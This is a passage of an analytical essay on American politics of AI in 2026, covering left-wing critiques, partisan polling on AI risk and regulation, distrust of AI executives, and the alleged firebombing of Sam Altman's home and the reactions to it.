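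Much of the left's case against AI holds even though the autocomplete view is wrong. Doctorow worries that bosses will fire good workers and replace them with AI that can't do the work, which can happen whenever a boss believes a sales pitch. Where AI can do the work, complaints about who owns it and who gets the profits become more urgent. But the argument against the warnings becomes weaker, because it relies on AI being too stupid to do people's jobs and therefore too stupid to threaten their lives.

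### Merchant's reply and Bracy's

Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labour, answered Kagan-Kans in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He points to polls in which Americans are more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, to successful local campaigns against data centres, and to majority support for regulation in states such as New York, Colorado and California. When actors and screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to stop studios from using AI against them, the public supported them. Merchant credits much of this to left-liberal criticism of AI over jobs, energy and the use of artists' work without permission. He suspects that people who accuse the left of ignorance want to change the subject.

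Kagan-Kans mostly asks whether left-wing intellectuals understand what AI can do, while Merchant asks whether the public shares the left's complaints about it. A movement can be wrong about the technology and still win the argument about who should control it. Merchant himself doesn't hold the view that AI is just autocomplete. On a Carnegie Endowment podcast, he said that he would not call AI useless and that there wasn't much dispute that it can write code.

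Merchant's reply is weakest on causation, because Americans may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with the left. He concedes that AI executives have contributed to that dislike by announcing that they intend to automate the world's jobs and might create a monster in the process. The right also has critics of the industry, such as Hawley and Bannon, and voters in both parties share much of the concern.

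Catherine Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, finds Merchant's rebuttal persuasive but mostly sides with his opponents. She leads TechEquity, which coordinates more than 40 left-leaning groups working on AI rules in California, so she knows the policy work Merchant praises. She thinks the left has gained ground largely because AI billionaires talk about their plans like comic-book villains. In her view, it matters little politically whether they are close to building superintelligence, because AI is already changing people's lives and the left needs a programme for that.

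She also thinks the left's message "lacks soul". The left talks about algorithmic bias and surveillance capitalism, while conservatives talk about children, relationships and what it means to be human. The most compelling argument for regulation she had heard came from Bannon. Sanders, Murphy and Pete Buttigieg come closest to what she wants from her own side, but she says their arguments aren't connected and advocacy groups haven't taken them up consistently. Part of the trouble is that progressive groups have less money than the right or the AI safety organisations. She also complains that the safety organisations seem to direct their harshest criticism at the left.

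Bracy reached some of these views at a conference in New Orleans, where the Future of Life Institute brought together people from what the organisers called the "Bernie-to-Bannon" continuum. She estimated that she had never met 97% of them. They included religious leaders, right-leaning influencers and parents whose children had been harmed or had died after using chatbots. Over two days they agreed on a declaration that combined limits on corporate power with the protection of families. In September Sanders and Bannon both attended an AI conference in Washington, a week before Sanders unveiled his bill.

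## Do Republicans and Democrats disagree about AI?

Many voters in both parties share Sanders's and Bannon's unease about AI. Most Democrats and most Republicans think AI is moving too fast, and large majorities of both want the government to keep it under human control. But their views have diverged during 2026. Democrats now take the risks of AI more seriously than Republicans do, and Republicans have a more favorable view of most AI companies.

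### Is AI moving too fast?

In February, 63% of American adults said AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% said too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Four later polls give separate figures for each party. The first was an Economist/YouGov poll from May, reported in Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026). YouGov published a repeat three weeks later (YouGov, 2026) and asked again in July. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports the fourth, in which AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked 2,140 adults a similar question in September.

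| Poll (2026) | Answer | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | Advancing too quickly | 71% | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | Advancing too quickly | 65% | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| YouGov, 25–27 July | Advancing too quickly | 63% | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% | 22 |

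Majorities of both parties gave the same answer every time. The gap between the parties seems to more than double between May and September, but part of the increase may come from the change of pollster. About 11% of people in YouGov's July poll chose none of the three answers, while almost everyone in AP-NORC's poll chose one. Republicans who were unsure may have told AP-NORC that the pace was about right. The changes between YouGov's polls are small enough to be due to chance.

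A gap of 22 points is too wide to be chance, though, because AP-NORC's margin of error was 2.9 points for the whole sample and would be only a few points more for each party. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), the Associated Press story on the poll, quotes a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque who has "all the normal concerns" about AI and worries that it will make people lazy. She expects it to keep progressing, but "the speed doesn't really bother me".

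AP-NORC also asked what the government should prioritise in its approach to AI. About 8 in 10 adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both. Their answers were also similar on promoting innovation, which only about half of adults rated that highly. Republicans put more weight on economic growth and on competing with countries like China, and Democrats on limiting environmental harm, all issues the parties already disagreed about before most voters had heard of ChatGPT.

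Respondents give up nothing by saying they favour human control, so agreement on it is weak evidence of support for any particular law. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, included a question with a trade-off, and 86% favoured making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. Asked what American AI companies should do, 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Because only 9% opposed the standards, most Republicans must either support them or have no opinion.

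### How the worry changed sides

From 2021, when Pew began asking, until 2025, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said so, according to Pew's text as it appears in prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Both figures include independents who lean towards a party. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) finds that concern among adults overall grew in the years up to June 2026.

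At first, people on the right were at least as likely as people on the left to fear that AI could threaten humanity. A 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, covered in NTD's *Majority of Americans Believe AI Threatens Humanity’s Future, Poll Finds*, found that 70% of people who had voted for Trump in 2020 thought so, compared with 60% of Biden's voters. AIPI, an institute that campaigns for AI regulation, found a smaller gap that year. Its *Poll shows overwhelming concern about risks from AI* reported that 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.

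By 2026 the left was clearly more afraid of AI than the right. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives the most useful comparison, because it has figures from the same pollster for 2023 and 2026. The share of liberals who worried that AI would wipe out humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

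Two other polls also found Democrats more concerned than Republicans. In March 2026, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. Six months later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious".

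Liberals and conservatives show issue polarisation, at least on how dangerous AI is. Almost the whole gap comes from liberals becoming more afraid of extinction from AI, while conservatives' fear has hardly changed since 2023. So far, this doesn't look like climate change, where Democratic politicians' support for the science put Republican voters off it. These figures show no sign that Sanders and Murphy have put conservatives off the idea that AI could cause extinction.

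A less reassuring possibility is that events in 2026, such as the Hugging Face break-in, would have made conservatives as worried as liberals if Trump had not been telling conservatives that AI was a race to win. The two effects could have cancelled out, leaving conservatives' level of worry flat, and two polls three years apart can't rule this out.

The share of Americans who fear extinction also depends heavily on the question.

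- In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".
- In a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, as reported by Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.
- When YouGov tested a claim by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed.

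Advocates and opponents can both cite accurate figures, since three-quarters of Americans fear for human survival but only about a fifth believe superintelligence would kill everyone. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably be "concerned" and still answer no to the other two questions. Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to do harm or AI agents doing harm on their own, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose AI agents.

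### Agreement about pace, division over companies

Axios (2026) reported in May that 44% of Republicans had become more positive about AI over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. The Axios Harris Poll 100 scores the reputations of the 100 most visible brands in America. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X also widened.

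Anthropic was the exception, with a gap of only 1 point, even though Trump had denounced it as "woke" in February during its dispute with the Pentagon. It also had a better reputation than OpenAI, ranking 15th to OpenAI's 68th. But Republicans favoured OpenAI by 12 points, so they may well have scored Anthropic lower than they otherwise would have scored an AI company. The poll included Anthropic for the first time that year (Washington Times, 2026), so there is no earlier score to show whether Trump's attack hurt its reputation among Republicans.

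John Gerzema, the head of The Harris Poll, told Axios that his surveys had shown large technology companies as "more left, more progressive" for a decade, but that all the AI firms except Anthropic had since shifted to the right. Democrats saw the companies move towards Trump in those years. The widening gap could come from Republicans liking OpenAI more, Democrats liking it less, or both, but the cause can't be determined from the gap alone.

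These results are compatible with the polls on pace because people can think AI is advancing too fast and still expect to benefit from it. In YouGov's poll of 29 May to 1 June, 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly and 46% expected it to have a positive effect on their own lives. Those shares add up to 112%, so at least 12% of Republicans must have held both views, and the true figure is probably a good deal higher. Only 28% of Republicans expected AI to affect them badly, while Democrats were more likely to expect harm than benefit.

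"More positive than a year ago" also describes a change in opinion, so a Republican who went from hating AI to mildly disliking it belongs in the 44% and can still want it slowed down. A reputation score is an even weaker measure of policy views, because it measures what someone thinks of a company. A Democrat may want OpenAI slowed down because he distrusts Altman and thinks he is too close to Trump, while a Republican may want the same because he fears for his job as a truck driver. They would answer Harris very differently even though they would give AP-NORC the same answer.

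Agreement between the parties on the pace of AI development helps people who want safety rules, but it may not hold if they campaign against particular executives. "Independent safety standards" have support from 86% of the public, while a campaign against Altman and Musk personally would probably do better among Democrats than among Republicans.

### Trust in the executives

The executives are unpopular enough that such a campaign would appeal to some people. In August 2026, CNBC and Generation Lab asked just over 1,000 adults aged 18 to 34 which of nine executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026), a Futurism article, reports the following results.

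| Executive | Role | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Karp | Chief executive of Palantir | 81% don't trust |
| Peter Thiel | Investor, co-founder of Palantir | 79% don't trust |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive of Meta | 71% don't trust |
| Elon Musk | Head of xAI | 70% don't trust |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | 69% don't trust |
| Satya Nadella | Chief executive of Microsoft | 35% trust, the best of the nine |

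The headline describes mistrust as hatred, which the survey didn't ask about. Many people who don't hate car makers still wouldn't trust them to set their own emissions limits. Some of the mistrust is probably partisan, since young voters lean Democratic, and the order of the names is consistent with this. Karp and Thiel, who ranked lowest, are closely associated with military and surveillance work and with the right, while Nadella keeps out of politics more than anyone else in the table.

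Distrust of AI executives can't all be partisan, because older people and Republicans share it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 45% of adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much", and 3% had a lot. Gallup (2026) asked a milder question about businesses in general and found that 27% of Americans trusted them at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Republicans were the most trusting group. Among adults under 30, the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41% in a year.

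Most people who hear an executive warn about AI already doubt him, and their doubts predate the events of 2026. In 2023, AIPI found that 82% of voters didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI.

### Which party do people trust?

Neither party has gained much from this. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted from 27 February to 3 March (The Washington Times, 2026), asked which party was better at handling AI. In NBC's report, carried by The Greek Courier (2026), 20% chose the Republicans, 19% chose the Democrats, 33% said neither and 24% said they were about the same. Each party's share was lower than on any other issue in the poll. Bill McInturff, the Republican pollster on the team, called the issue "up for grabs". Seven months later, AP-NORC got almost the same result, with 23% trusting the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

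A Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in April seems to contradict this. It found that 51% thought the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error (Fox News, 2026). That leaves only 3% for all other answers. Among Republicans, 84% chose their own party. But when AP-NORC let people say "neither", only about half of each party's supporters preferred their own party on AI, and roughly 3 in 10 trusted neither.

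Comparing the two polls gives a rough idea of how partisan AI could become. About a third of Republicans seem to have no particular faith in their party on the issue but will side with it over the Democrats when "neither" isn't an option, as is usually the case in an election.

Republicans and Democrats have each had more confidence in the government to regulate AI when their own party held the White House. In 2025, according to Pew figures in The Washington Times, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI well. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports from a February survey that Democrats had become the party with less confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. Overall confidence hardly changed as the parties largely switched positions. Fox News found in January 2026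 that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, about the same as in 2023.

If that is how people answer, part of today's gap in worry may also be about Trump. Democrats who think a hostile government is in charge of a dangerous technology have more reason to fear it. The gap would then probably narrow, or even reverse, under a Democratic president. Republicans were the more worried party while Biden was in office, which fits this explanation, but other things also changed in those years, above all the technology.

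### Who uses AI at work

Democrats worry about AI more than Republicans do, but they also use it more at work. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, uses data from a large Gallup panel of workers. In the first quarter of 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans reported using AI frequently in their jobs. Democrats also used it for a wider range of tasks.

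The difference in AI use between the parties is mostly a difference in education. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40% of graduates and 20% of non-graduates in each party use AI frequently, and that half of Democrats but only a quarter of Republicans are graduates. Then 30% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans would be frequent users, even though Democrats and Republicans with the same education are equally likely to use AI frequently.

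Democrats use AI at work more often than Republicans do, which may well influence what they think of it. But when Bloom and Makridis compare people with similar education, the gap shrinks and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. When they also account for occupation and industry, Republicans use AI more. Democrats more often have jobs where AI is useful and employers who encourage it. The study doesn't support the idea that conservatives avoid AI, or liberals embrace it, out of political conviction.

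Until the end of 2025, Democrats and Republicans did not differ measurably in how likely they thought they were to lose their jobs to AI. A gap of 4.2 points appeared in the first quarter of 2026, and differences in the kind of work people did could not explain it. In the Axios Harris poll that spring, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages. The parties seem to be diverging faster in their beliefs about AI than in their behaviour.

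### Does ideology matter less than perceived risk?

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people's views on regulating AI depend on how risky they think it is rather than whether they are left-wing or right-wing. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people, 2,012 of them in the United States and the rest in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom.

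The researchers asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. They also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Because these features varied at random, the researchers could work out how much each one affected a proposal's chance of being chosen.

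People chose the proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. Those who saw AI as a risk to society preferred safety more strongly than those who saw it as an opportunity, and were also more likely to agree that AI requires regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted that people on the left would favor government control more, but left–right ideology made no significant difference to either result.

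The finding about risk is not very surprising, because people who consider AI dangerous are likely to want it regulated. The finding about ideology is more surprising, but there are three reasons not to read it as evidence that the American parties agree.

1. The study measured ideology by views on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, and left party out. A follower of Bannon who wants higher taxes on billionaires could count as left-wing.
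2. The analysis pools seven countries. A real divide among 2,012 Americans could disappear in an average that includes China and India, where left and right mean different things.
3. Party may work through perceived risk. If Democrats support regulation more because they have come to see AI as more dangerous, then a regression that already accounts for perceived risk will give party no credit for it.

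The third point matters more now than when Lundgren and Tallberg ran their survey, because by September 2026 Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious.

Other research is divided. Clearer Thinking, which studies how people reason, collected American data in October 2025 and found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI, though conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. But NatCen, a British social research institute, cites 2023 work by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggesting that ideology shapes support for AI regulation more than self-interest does.

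The wording of the policy may explain some of the disagreement. Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 American adults that April and found that support for a pause on some AI research did not vary by party, but support for regulating AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines did. A pause is more drastic, but "regulation" and a federal agency remind Republicans of their decades-long fight over federal regulation.

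### Does it matter who gives the warning?

To settle whether the messenger affects how people respond to a safety warning, researchers could show the same warning to several randomly chosen groups and attribute it to a Republican senator for one group, a Democrat for another, and an AI executive for a third. Any difference in how the groups responded would be due to the messenger.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a looser test by Engagious, a firm that tries out political messages. In July and August, the firm played scripts about AI risk to separate focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, were warning of it. Liberals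 found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the second round, Engagious dropped the three executives and told the story of the Hugging Face break-in. The new version had a "sizable persuasive effect", and listeners no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering. Most had never heard of the break-in, although it had been public for weeks, and many were horrified.

The groups were small, and people were not randomly assigned to scripts. Engagious also made other changes in the second script, adding an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction and replacing a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Most importantly, it replaced a speaker with an event, so the results can't show how conservatives would have responded to the same warning from Hawley.

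Even so, the people in these groups reacted to executives' warnings differently from some commentators on their own side. Left-wing writers like Bode treat the warnings as salesmanship, but the ordinary liberals believed them. Bannon treats them as an admission against interest, but the ordinary conservatives were unmoved. Liberals and conservatives both backed six specific measures, including federal tests, incident reporting and a kill switch, whether or not they were worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted these more readily than "more regulation" in general. Some of the conservative men feared that nothing would bind China, but most of those men still supported a binding international agreement.

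In a poll at the start of June, YouGov asked people whether they agreed with several statements about AI, without saying who had made them. One, adapted from an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV, was that AI doesn't know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean, and 83% agreed. People who disliked the pope agreed with his ideas about as often as people who liked him. YouGov didn't show the statements to a second group with his name attached, so the poll doesn't measure how much the name matters.

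### Do these opinions decide votes?

All of this may matter little if people don't vote on AI. At the end of 2025, some Democratic strategists wanted their party to be "proudly, loudly, without reservations, anti-AI", but Vox's *The political backlash to AI is overstated* (2025) disputed their premise. Axios took the opposite view in May, placing AI alongside jobs, the economy, immigration and climate change as an election issue.

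Most of the evidence suggests that AI is not a top issue for voters. In the poll that Jain describes, taken between 29 May and 3 June, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters both thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct and left it out of their top two. After the midterms, hardly anyone named AI as the reason for their vote. More than half of voters called it an important factor when an exit poll asked about it directly, but that doesn't show that many of them changed their vote because of it.

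It is strange that some voters expect AI to end humanity but rank it below the price of groceries. Jain and his colleagues think the danger stays theoretical for voters until they can see it in their own lives. Some people may also think no politician can do anything about it, in which case it would make sense to vote on something else. The truck driver in the Associated Press story, who pictures self-driving lorries on his motorway day and night, said of AI's future, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

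Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres, the part of AI that voters can see, featured prominently in major races. The parties are less divided over them than one might expect. In YouGov's poll at the start of June, 64% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed building one in their own community, while 22% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were in favour. A candidate who opposes a local data centre can therefore win votes from both parties without mentioning superintelligence. Those voters may count AI as a major factor in their choice without having any view on whether it could cause human extinction.

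The polling is still useful to politicians because weak opinions can change quickly. Jain compares AI with abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, polls showed that overturning it was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. A serious AI disaster might also have a larger political effect than polls suggest, and the focus groups' reaction to the Hugging Face story suggests that even a fairly small incident can persuade people if they hear about it.

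People with weak opinions are also the most likely to take their position from a party leader. Republicans who say AI is moving too fast but don't care much about the issue could change their minds if Trump spent a month arguing that it isn't. Democrats could just as easily decide that any warning from an AI billionaire is a trick.

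## Hostility toward AI executives, and who is blamed for it

Most Americans who distrust AI executives do not act on it. Among those who did in 2026, senators scolded the executives, graduates booed speakers who praised AI, and a man allegedly tried to kill Sam Altman. After the April attack on Altman's home, some supporters of the industry blamed people who warn about extinction, while some critics blamed the executives for frightening the public.

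### Hostility within the law

Politicians and commentators on both sides have criticised, mocked and tried to punish AI companies.

| Kind of hostility | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | Ro Khanna said nobody could trust billionaires to keep people safe (October 2026) | Bernie Moreno accused Dario Amodei of "panic-inducing commentary" (October 2026) |
| Ridicule | Catherine Bracy compared AI billionaires to comic-book villains (2026) | John Curtis said executives were tripping over their own shoelaces (October 2026) |
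| Shunning | Chris Murphy wanted Democrats to make the industry's political money an issue (October 2026) | Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products (February 2026) |
| Legal pressure | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed prison terms of up to 20 years (September 2026) | Josh Hawley announced a Senate investigation of Meta (August 2025) |

The harshest shunning came from an administration that usually defends AI companies, and it targeted only one of them. The prison terms in Sanders and Casar's bill would apply to people who broke a future ban on superintelligence, not to Altman or Amodei for what they have done so far. The bill also includes a "corporate death penalty," a phrase that ordinarily means dissolving a company. None of these politicians appears to have called for violence against an executive.

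Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026), an NPR report, describes students booing speakers at several graduation ceremonies that May. On 8 May, Gloria Caulfield, a property executive, told graduates of the University of Central Florida that AI was "the next industrial revolution", and the boos started almost at once. "OK, I struck a chord," she said. The next day Scott Borchetta, a record executive, told graduates of Middle Tennessee State University that AI was rewriting music production as they sat there. When they booed, he answered, "Deal with it." As the booing continued, he told them to do something about it and to make the tool work for them. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was also jeered.

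Caulfield and Borchetta don't run AI companies, so the graduates were probably booing what they said about AI more than the speakers themselves. The graduates were about to look for work, and the speakers were telling them that AI was about to change it. Nobody polled the crowds, so we don't know how many of those booing were Democrats or Republicans, or how many had any view about human extinction from AI.

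### The attack on Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's property in San Francisco and set fire to the top of a driveway gate. Nobody was hurt. At about 5 a.m., police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had allegedly struck the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down with people inside.

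The federal case began with an affidavit by an FBI agent, Villalobos (2026), in *Criminal Complaint*. According to the affidavit, police found Moreno-Gama carrying a three-part document that he had apparently written. In the first part, the writer admits to trying to kill Altman, encourages others to commit similar crimes, and lists executives and investors. The second part discusses humanity's "impending extinction" by AI, and the third is a letter to Altman in case he survived. Moreno-Gama seems to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day. Such an affidavit has to show only probable cause, which is enough for an arrest but well short of the proof needed for a conviction.

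The man accused of the Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home faces federal and state charges. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, a term that includes firebombs under federal law. California charged him with eight offences, including the attempted murder of Altman and of a security guard. Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that the state charges carry 19 years to life in prison, and that US attorney Craig Missakian promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism.

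His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had been in an acute mental health crisis and called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). He pleaded not guilty to all state charges on 5 May.

Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* describes a bail hearing that month. The prosecutor said Moreno-Gama had planned for weeks and that it was "frankly luck" that nobody died. Ward described a young man with no criminal record who had worked at a pizzeria, attended community college, and started seeing a psychiatrist in February as his mental health declined. Another defense lawyer asked whether the court would treat the case the same way if the alleged victim were not a billionaire, a suggestion the prosecutor called "offensive and untrue". The judge accepted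 that Moreno-Gama might be seriously ill but kept him in jail to protect the public.

Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were trying in June to identify a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout. They suspected that she might have helped him, but the call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

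The court heard on 8 July that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant gets treatment instead of a trial. According to Rodríguez (2026), in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, his lawyers were not pursuing diversion at the time. Ward said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment. The state and federal cases were both still pending at that point, and the judge set a hearing for 19 August to decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial.

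### The gunfire two days later

Early on Sunday 12 April, someone apparently fired a gun from a car near Altman's home. News outlets quickly connected this to the firebomb. Broadband Breakfast's *Opposition Toward OpenAI Brings Two Violent Attacks on CEO's Home* (2026) presented the two incidents as evidence that criticism of AI had turned violent. Shapiro (2026) was more careful, reporting in ABC News's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* that it was unclear whether anyone had deliberately targeted the house.

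The shooting probably wasn't an attack on Altman. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026) does not mention him. Police arrested two people for negligent discharge, the offence of firing a gun carelessly. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News (2026) that the incident had no connection to Altman and that nothing indicated his home was the target. OpenAI had strong reason to take a second attack seriously, so its denial carries considerable weight. Anyone who cites "two attacks" on Altman as a sign of rising violence is probably including this shooting by mistake.

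### Who blamed whom

On 12 April, the day before prosecutors made the charges public, Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who advises the White House on AI, wrote on X that "doomers" needed to "take a serious look at what they have helped incite". *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, a *Washington Post* story published in *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, reports that other industry supporters in the White House and Silicon Valley also blamed AI's detractors for creating a climate of fear.

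Some X users answered that AI executives had often said their technology could cause a disaster. Altman, for example, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. If talk of extinction incites violence, then Altman helped incite the attack on his own home, which Krishnan presumably didn't mean to imply. Krishnan could reply that calling a technology dangerous is different from saying that the people who build it are about to kill your family. That distinction is reasonable, but it is an objection to certain ways of warning about AI, not to everyone who thinks AI might kill us.

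The word "doomer" blurs this distinction. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) report the case soberly in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, but *Fortune* called the accused "a 20-year-old AI doomer" in the headline. The same label would fit the Google DeepMind engineer who thinks catastrophe is likely and responded by endorsing a bill.

Altman was more generous to his critics than Krishnan was. Hours after the attack, he published a photograph of his husband and their toddler, hoping it might dissuade the next attacker. He wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He also said he sympathised with anti-technology feelings because technology isn't always good for everyone. In a statement quoted in a CNN story that KRDO carried, OpenAI said that robust debate is an important part of a healthy democracy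 and that there was no place for violence against anyone on any side.

San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, also asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Unlike Krishnan, she did not say whose.

### What the activist groups said

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). It said that the accused, Moreno-Gama, had joined its public chat server on Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, but had played no other part in the group.

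According to PauseAI, none of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators had flagged one as ambiguous. Fortune (2026) links him to a message from December 2025 saying that midnight was close and it was time to act. The message sounds sinister in hindsight, but it could also have been a call for peaceful political action, such as phoning senators. He was much less ambiguous in a conversation with the hosts of an AI podcast. According to KRDO, he spoke of doing to technology executives what someone had done to the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, who was shot dead in 2024.

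Stop AI, a smaller group known for more confrontational protests, also condemned the violence and said he was not a member. In a separate incident in November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat by a man associated with Stop AI. The group had lost contact with the man, and it alerted the big AI companies' security teams and published a warning, although it knew of no specific threat.

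The attack did not help the peaceful campaigners. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, told *Fortune* that it happened while she was flying to Washington to prepare a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and that she was asked about a firebomb when she landed.

Other people who worry about AI also rejected violence. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said on the day of the attack that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, thought it wrong to blame the safety community. But he said that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, so preventing radicalisation "needs to be an active, ongoing effort". His response seems better than either Krishnan's accusation or a flat denial that the ideas played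 any part in the attack.

### Sympathy and applause

In *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house*, Roytburg (2026) found that older people commenting online mostly expressed sympathy for Altman, though they argued over whether to blame Stop AI, the press or Altman himself. On Instagram and TikTok, which have younger users, most of the comments she saw approved of the attack, and some demanded the suspect's release.

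Roytburg connects this to a Gallup poll of Generation Z, which was then entering the job market. More than half of respondents used AI regularly, but fewer than a fifth felt hopeful about it. About a third said it made them angry, and nearly half said afraid. But the poll asked about AI, and anger at a technology is very different from wanting someone to burn down its maker's house.

The comments are weak evidence of what young people think. Nobody knows how old the commenters were, people who were merely shocked had little reason to comment, and provocative comments tend to rise to the top of a feed. A few hundred cheering comments can therefore make that reaction seem typical of a generation.

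Alex Hanna, co-author of *The AI Con*, told Roytburg that most people who are angry at AI are ordinary consumers who didn't get what the industry promised them. Others fear for their jobs, or have had someone use AI against them. Hanna thinks grouping them with people who fear extinction misses what drives the anger. If she is right, the people applauding the attack had different grievances from the man accused of it, and softer talk about extinction would do little to reduce the applause.

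### Did left and right react differently?

The evidence of a difference between left and right is anecdotal. Krishnan worked for a Republican White House and belongs to the industry right, which already blamed safety warnings for bad laws and now blamed them for violence too. Hanna, a critic from the left, pointed to broken promises and layoffs. Both saw the attack as support for what they already believed, but quotations from two people cannot show how millions of Republicans and Democrats felt.

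The generational divide might be partly partisan, since young Americans lean Democratic, or it might have nothing to do with party. A young follower of Steve Bannon who hates the "broligarchs" could have left the same comments as a young socialist. To find out, a pollster would have to ask Democrats and Republicans of the same age what they thought of the attack.

Surveys about political violence in general find differences between political groups. In a 2024 survey covered by PsyPost's *MAGA Republicans are more likely to justify political violence, study finds*, supporters of Trump's movement were more willing than others to justify it. It would be a mistake to apply this result to AI executives, because people's willingness to excuse violence depends a good deal on who the victim is, and many of the best-known executives are now closer to Trump than to his opponents.

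### Do safety warnings lead to violence?

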